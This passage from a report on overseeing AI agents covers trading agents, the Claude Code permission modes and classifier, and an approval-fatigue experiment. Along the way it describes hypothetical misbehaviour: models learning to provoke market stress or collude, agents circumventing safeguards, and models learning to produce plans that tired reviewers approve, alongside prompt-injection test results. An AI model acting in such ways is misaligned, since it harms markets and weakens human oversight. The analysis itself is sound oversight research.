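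Detecting real skill in a trading agent takes years. If an agent beats its benchmark by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, it needs about (1.96 × 10/5)² ≈ 15 years of trading for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and its developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

Language models also give different answers to the same prompt. Wang ran agents on historical data and found that two runs of the same model, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 data was 8.7 points. Researchers can repeat each run in a historical test, but they cannot rerun a live contest, either with the same model or with a later one.

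Historical tests have their own problems, mainly because they can leak the future:

- **Memory.** Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.
- **Late news.** A simple rule that traded on company headlines appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date. Many of the headlines had come out after the market closed. With the correct times, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.
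- **Unrealistic trades.** *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) ran twelve strategies through the same simulated markets under six sets of assumptions about costs and completed orders. The ranking changed most in a short, volatile test with only two assets.

Wang tried to prevent such leaks and ran six models 91 times across a rising market, a falling one and a crash. No run showed statistically significant skill after Wang accounted for overall market movements and broad styles such as growth shares. These factors explained 78% of the return in the median run, and a simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent. This is the best evidence so far that these agents' returns come mostly from the market rather than from skill. Wang tested only small and mid-size models that made decisions once every five trading days, so stronger models or faster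 trading might do better.

Short tests are much more useful for studying behaviour, because one agent may make hundreds of decisions. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 DXAP positions into six groups by how volatile the asset had recently been. The median agent borrowed to trade at five times its stake in every group, even though volatility was nearly six times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest. Forced closures, which happen when losses use up the stake, rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile. The agents constantly received new market data, but it had almost no effect on how much they borrowed.

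### Overseeing a policy that changes

A firm that retrains periodically can test each new version before release. It can run the new version beside the old one, with the new version proposing orders but not sending them. This catches many errors but can't fully show what would happen in the market, because unsent orders don't move prices or provoke rivals. The firm should also test the new version on past crashes, since a policy trained mainly on a calm year may have learned that large positions are safe.

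An agent that learns while trading has no separate release to test, and asking a person to approve the slight change after every reward would be pointless. But if the firm treated none of these changes as material, it would defeat the purpose of the EU's rule on recording approvals. A workable compromise is to limit how far the agent's policy may change before it needs a new review. The FDA uses similar reasoning when it approves changes to medical devices in advance.

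Drift monitoring checks whether a trading program's policy has changed. Changes are slow to detect from results. If the program's average cost per order rises by 0.02% and the costs of individual orders have a standard deviation of 0.4%, the firm needs about 1,500 orders to distinguish the rise from chance. It can detect changes sooner by replaying a fixed set of market situations each night and comparing the program's orders with those of the approved version. Barton and colleagues did something similar with 416 recorded situations and several language models. The quality of the decisions was about the same across models, but some changed their choices much more often than others.

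Risk limits should be set outside the part of a trading agent that learns, so that rewards cannot teach the agent to loosen them. This also applies to agents that use language models. DXAP agents that stated how far the price could move before a forced closure had a forced closure in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% for agents that did not. Barton and colleagues think that stating the distance was a sign of aggressive intent, and conclude that the software that handles orders should enforce the limits. Prompts can still help. Wang found that an instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets cut one model's share in stocks by 30 percentage points. But at DXAP, users' written strategies often overrode their own setting for how often to trade, which a limit outside the model would have prevented.

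A firm can return to an earlier version of an agent only if it saved that version, including any memory and prompts, since an old model with new notes may not behave like the old agent. Even then, the old version may suit market conditions that have since changed. In the reversal example, restoring yesterday's estimate of +2 would make the program buy the losing shares again. A simple fixed strategy, or a halt in trading, may be a safer fallback.

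None of these controls is good at catching collusion, because colluding programs trade more cautiously than competing ones and are unlikely to hit a risk limit. A firm could repeat the forced-deviation test in a simulation to see whether its program punishes rivals. Limiting the program's memory might prevent price triggers, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make over-pruning worse. Detecting collusion in a live market would probably take a regulator that can see several firms' orders at once.

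### What central banks have proposed

The Bank of England's financial policy committee discussed AI agents in *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025, and was concerned that weaknesses in widely used models could spread through the financial system. News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* quotes the committee's warning that "models might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely. The committee also thought that such models could facilitate collusion. It did not claim that either had happened.

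A parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank disputed. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank was using simulations to study how AI agents might affect trading, focusing on herding, where many traders make the same move together.

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that she also doubted firms could rely on a human in the loop for every action. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) adds that the Bank was researching kill switches and wanted updated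 international rules. The Bank does not appear to have proposed specific rules since.

Herding is a good reason for a central bank to be involved, because a firm can test its own agent but can't know whether many others have learned to sell at the same moment. Like position limits, kill switches could make herding worse if many firms used them at once.

Dou and colleagues note that the US SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning. Regulators therefore seem willing to allow learning in a narrow task while they decide how to handle more independent agents.

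### The four questions for learning traders

1. Who selects the action? With Aiden, the client selects the shares and the amount, and the software selects the size and timing of each piece. A DX Terminal Pro user set some preferences and wrote a strategy, and the language model selected each trade.

2. Who carries it out? In both cases the software sends the orders without anyone approving them one by one.

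3. When can a person stop or reverse it? As at Knight, staff can stop further orders but can't simply undo completed trades. If an agent has learned something harmful, stopping it for the day doesn't remove the lesson, and someone has to retrain it or restore an earlier version.

4. Does behaviour change after deployment, and who approves the change? RBC describes Aiden as learning from its experience in the market, but has not made clear who approves what it learns. The model in DX Terminal Pro stayed the same for all 21 days, and the users approved most changes themselves by editing their settings and instructions.

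## General-purpose agents with user-set oversight

Users of DX Terminal Pro could change how their agents traded by editing a few settings. Coding agents, which write, run and test software, can also have a setting that determines whether they must ask before acting. The same model with the same tools can therefore switch between supportive and autonomous when the user changes that setting.

### One bug and five user roles

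In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They work one research request through all five, keeping the agent's model, tools and surroundings the same. The same exercise also works for code. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer wants to fix this with an agent that can read and edit files, run commands, browse the web and release new code to the live site.

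1. As an operator, the developer plans the work and does most of it. They suspect that a double click sends two payments, ask the agent to explain part of the code, and accept or ignore the lines it suggests. They test and release the fix themselves.
2. As a collaborator, the developer edits a plan that the agent has drafted, and the two divide the work. The agent writes a test that reproduces the double charge while the developer finds out which customers it affected. The developer can take over the agent's share at any time.
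3. As a consultant, the developer gives advice while the agent leads. The agent asks whether to disable the button after one click or have the server reject repeated payments, then builds the preferred option. The developer can request changes but may have no way to edit the agent's work directly.
4. As an approver, the developer hears from the agent only when it can't or shouldn't continue alone. It chooses the server fix, writes it and tests it. It stops to ask for a password to the payment company's test system, and again for permission to release the fix.
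5. As an observer, the developer can read a log and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise influence it. The agent finds the bug, fixes it and releases the new code. If the release fails, it tries another approach.

The agent is supportive at the first level and autonomous at the fifth. At the levels in between, the label depends on the step. A user acting as a collaborator already lets the agent carry out some commands without approval, and a user acting as an approver lets it do nearly everything except the release.

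Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes expert work and the approver role for tasks with many minor decisions. They see only narrow uses for the observer role, where an agent might work alone in a closed test environment or on material so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

### Agency and autonomy

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency. Agency is an agent's capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it grows with the tools the agent has. Autonomy is how far the agent's designers meant it to operate without the user. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has access to a whole computer but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

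The shop can therefore limit the agent by requiring approval before each release or by removing its release tool. Removing the tool is the stronger protection because a tired developer can't approve an action the agent is unable to take.

A lower autonomy level doesn't always mean much less risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks "approve". It is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

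Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of four dimensions, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and adapt their scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation. A system at the lowest level can act only as its user dictates. Their definition and that of Feng and colleagues differ on whether changing a setting changes an agent's autonomy. For Feng and colleagues, a capable agent becomes less autonomous if it has to consult its user before every step. A definition based on capacity is more useful for judging what the same agent could do if somebody removed that requirement.

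Capability is also hard to exclude from the measurement. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent alone, then gradually adding user help until it completes enough tasks. A weak agent will need more help however its designers set it up.

### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. They compare agents' benefits and risks for values such as accuracy, privacy, security and safety, and conclude that risks to people grow as users hand over control. An early mistake can spread through a long chain of actions. An agent that writes new code may also get around a safeguard in a way its developers didn't foresee.

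Mitchell and colleagues draw a lesson from 1980, when US computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against such risks, and they prefer agents that leave people some control.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could compensate for human error and irrationality. Some also expect that artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level ability) would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. Their position is reasonable, but it assumes that human control would prevent errors more often than it introduced them, an assumption Feng and colleagues doubt for some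 very complex work.

The position is also unclear about coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues' table of agent levels gives the top level to any system that creates and runs new code, which would include a coding agent whose user approves every command. Their written definition is narrower because it requires the agent to go beyond preset constraints. The narrower definition is easier to defend, but the argument then depends on how well those constraints work, including the people who approve the agent's actions.

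### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the US AI company Anthropic, lets users choose a permission mode. The main ones are:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Very little that edits files, runs commands or reaches the network |
| Accept edits | Edit files in the project folder, and move, copy or delete them there |
| Plan | Explore the project and propose changes, but not edit the code until the user approves the plan |
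| Auto | Most actions, subject to review by a second AI model, called the classifier |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without the classifier's review |

A user in a terminal can move between most of these modes by pressing Shift+Tab, a keyboard version of Fox and Khan's "flick of a switch".

The program enforces the permission rules, and the model can't change them. According to Anthropic, written instructions affect only what Claude tries to do. If a developer types "never delete the customer database", the model will probably comply, but a rule that denies the delete command blocks it in every mode.

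In auto mode, the classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and current versions start interactive sessions in it on nearly all plans.

Manual mode doesn't fit any of the five user roles well. The agent plans, as it does for an approver, but the developer must authorise even small steps, as an operator would. Users may also misjudge what a setting requires. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

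### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from late 2025 and early 2026. The data were Claude Code sessions, which could be studied from start to finish, and nearly a million separate tool calls, such as running code or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude read this material instead of reading it themselves. Claude judged from the context of each tool call whether a person was involved, and found signs of human involvement in 73% of calls. Anthropic treats such figures as upper bounds because checks on internal data showed that Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

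In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic thinks that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for problems. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step can refuse the next one and so has little need to interrupt. But the data cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

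Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so more interruptions aren't evidence that users catch dangerous actions. People also seemed less involved in harder work. Claude found human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

The agent's own questions partly made up for this. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In February, Anthropic called these stops an important kind of oversight, but its current documentation describes auto mode as nudging Claude to keep working without stopping to ask such questions. Anthropic's measurements may overstate how often the agent now consults its users.

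The study covers one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Code is unusually easy to test before release, so supervision may develop differently in law or medicine. Anthropic also couldn't always distinguish real work from tests. It concluded that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its later data on approvals partly support it.

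### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because nearly all the requests may be safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything automatically.

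To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for what they knew was a coding study. During each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could never actually run. Anthropic gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier. Its published counts imply these results:

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
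|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 89.6%, so the human check would have added almost nothing. The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

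The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably be more careful, though perhaps not enough to close a gap of 75 percentage points. The test also didn't measure how often the classifier blocks safe commands.

A better check on each command doesn't guarantee fewer accidents overall. Auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands, while the testers let through 86%. If auto mode led developers to give agents more work, and the agents attempted eight times as many dangerous commands as a result, about as many would get through as with the testers. This is a real possibility, because auto mode is meant to let agents work unattended for longer.

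Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work.

In another test, an outside company tried prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence about the classifier, because even without the classifier, attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time.

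Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This may work better than asking them to approve actions constantly, if the reviews are rare enough that people take them seriously.

### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the damage can outlast a single tiring session. They argue that people who supervise agents lose practice, as Bainbridge said operators do. They add that an agent produces more than anyone can follow, so its supervisor falls back on shortcuts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so any lasting effect would have plenty of time to build up.

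Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite several kinds of evidence:

- In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
- Other research links sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill.
- An experiment with essay writers found lower brain connectivity in those who used a language model.
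- Developers have described supervising coding agents as tedious and said that they lose touch with the code.

This evidence is only suggestive. Writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and people who enjoy the work may be less likely to write about it. Anthropic's experiment shows that attention fades within a session, but a night's sleep might restore it. A study that followed the same developers for months and regularly tested them with planted errors would be much more convincing.

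Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn of a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains its model on them, the model may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept. Later users would then find it even harder to notice mistakes.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest remedies for both developers and employers. An agent could ask users to record their own view before it shows its recommendation or, before a risky step, ask what evidence would change their mind. It could also group related actions into one review and leave checks that need no judgement to software. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them practise without AI and stop rewarding sheer output. They could also plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them. The researchers acknowledge that planting errors is a form of workplace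 surveillance, which managers could misuse to evaluate performance.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. Agents may also change too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users is weak evidence of adaptation, for the reasons above.

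Better explanations and logs would help, but less than others expect, because people need time and attention to read them and a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. A third group hopes that better training will make agents safe enough to need no supervision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on users' approval would rely on the same weakened judgement.

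In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, so for individual commands, improving the classifier seems better than trying to keep people alert. But Claude Code's classifier is by default another Claude model, so it could miss the same problems as the agent it checks. It also screens for harmful actions and doesn't assess design choices, such as whether the shop should disable its payment button or reject repeated payments on the server. People seem more engaged with these choices, given how often they reject plans, although some rejections may reflect taste rather than careful review.

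### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 accepted that people can't approve every action in a long task. They favoured human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Approval requirements could then loosen, but only as the agent proved reliable. The reasoning behind Utah's staged medical review is similar.

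This is harder to reconcile with Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument, because people stop carefully checking an agent that proves reliable. The two approaches are compatible if a good record means that a person makes fewer decisions but still has enough time and practice to make the rest well. The shop might let an agent with a good record edit and test code freely while a developer continues to review every release.

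As in Utah, a good record on one task is little evidence of how the agent will do on a different one, such as its first attempt to move a customer database. Auto mode only partly follows the Singapore approach. Anthropic tested it before making it the default, but new users get it before the agent has any record on their own code.

### How behaviour can change while the model stays fixed

A language model assigns a probability P(a | x, w) to each possible action a, where x is the text in its current input and w is its weights, the numbers set during training. Changing x can change the action even if w stays the same.

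For a coding agent, x includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the agent's developer), notes about the project, the conversation so far and the results of earlier commands. Suppose the shop's agent spends ten minutes running every test, and the developer using it complains. The agent saves a note to skip the slow tests. A month later, while changing the refund code, it follows the note and skips the one test that would have revealed a mistake. Like a trading agent that keeps notes on its losses, it has become adaptive without retraining.

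Permissions can also adapt. If a user clicks "don't ask again", the program stops requesting approval for that kind of command. The saved note, by contrast, changes what the agent tries to do. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used bypass mode.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular model, set of prompts, set of tools and environment, and a change to any of them could invalidate it. This makes sense for a company that updates its agent a few times a year but would be impractical for an agent that rewrites its notes every day, unless the certificate covered limits that the notes couldn't alter.

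Liu and colleagues take a blunter approach, scoring long-term memory as high risk. That score alone puts an agent in their top tier, even if a person approves every action. The rating may be excessive for an agent that remembers only a preferred coding style, but it gives the company a reason to find out what the agent stores.

### The four questions for manual and auto mode

Manual mode is supportive as long as the user reads the requests. If the user approves them without reading, the agent is autonomous in practice, without the classifier to check it.

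| | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the action? | The agent proposes it, and the user accepts or rejects it | The agent, within limits set by the permission rules and the classifier |
| Who carries it out? | The agent, once the user approves | The agent |
| When can a person stop or reverse it? | Before most consequential actions, and by interrupting the agent during its work | By interrupting the agent, or afterwards if the action is reversible. A developer can restore an earlier version of the code but can't recall a leaked password |
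| Does behaviour change after deployment, and who approves the change? | Yes. The user controls instructions and permissions but may not review every saved note. Anthropic releases new versions of the model and program | The same, except that Anthropic can also change how the classifier judges actions |
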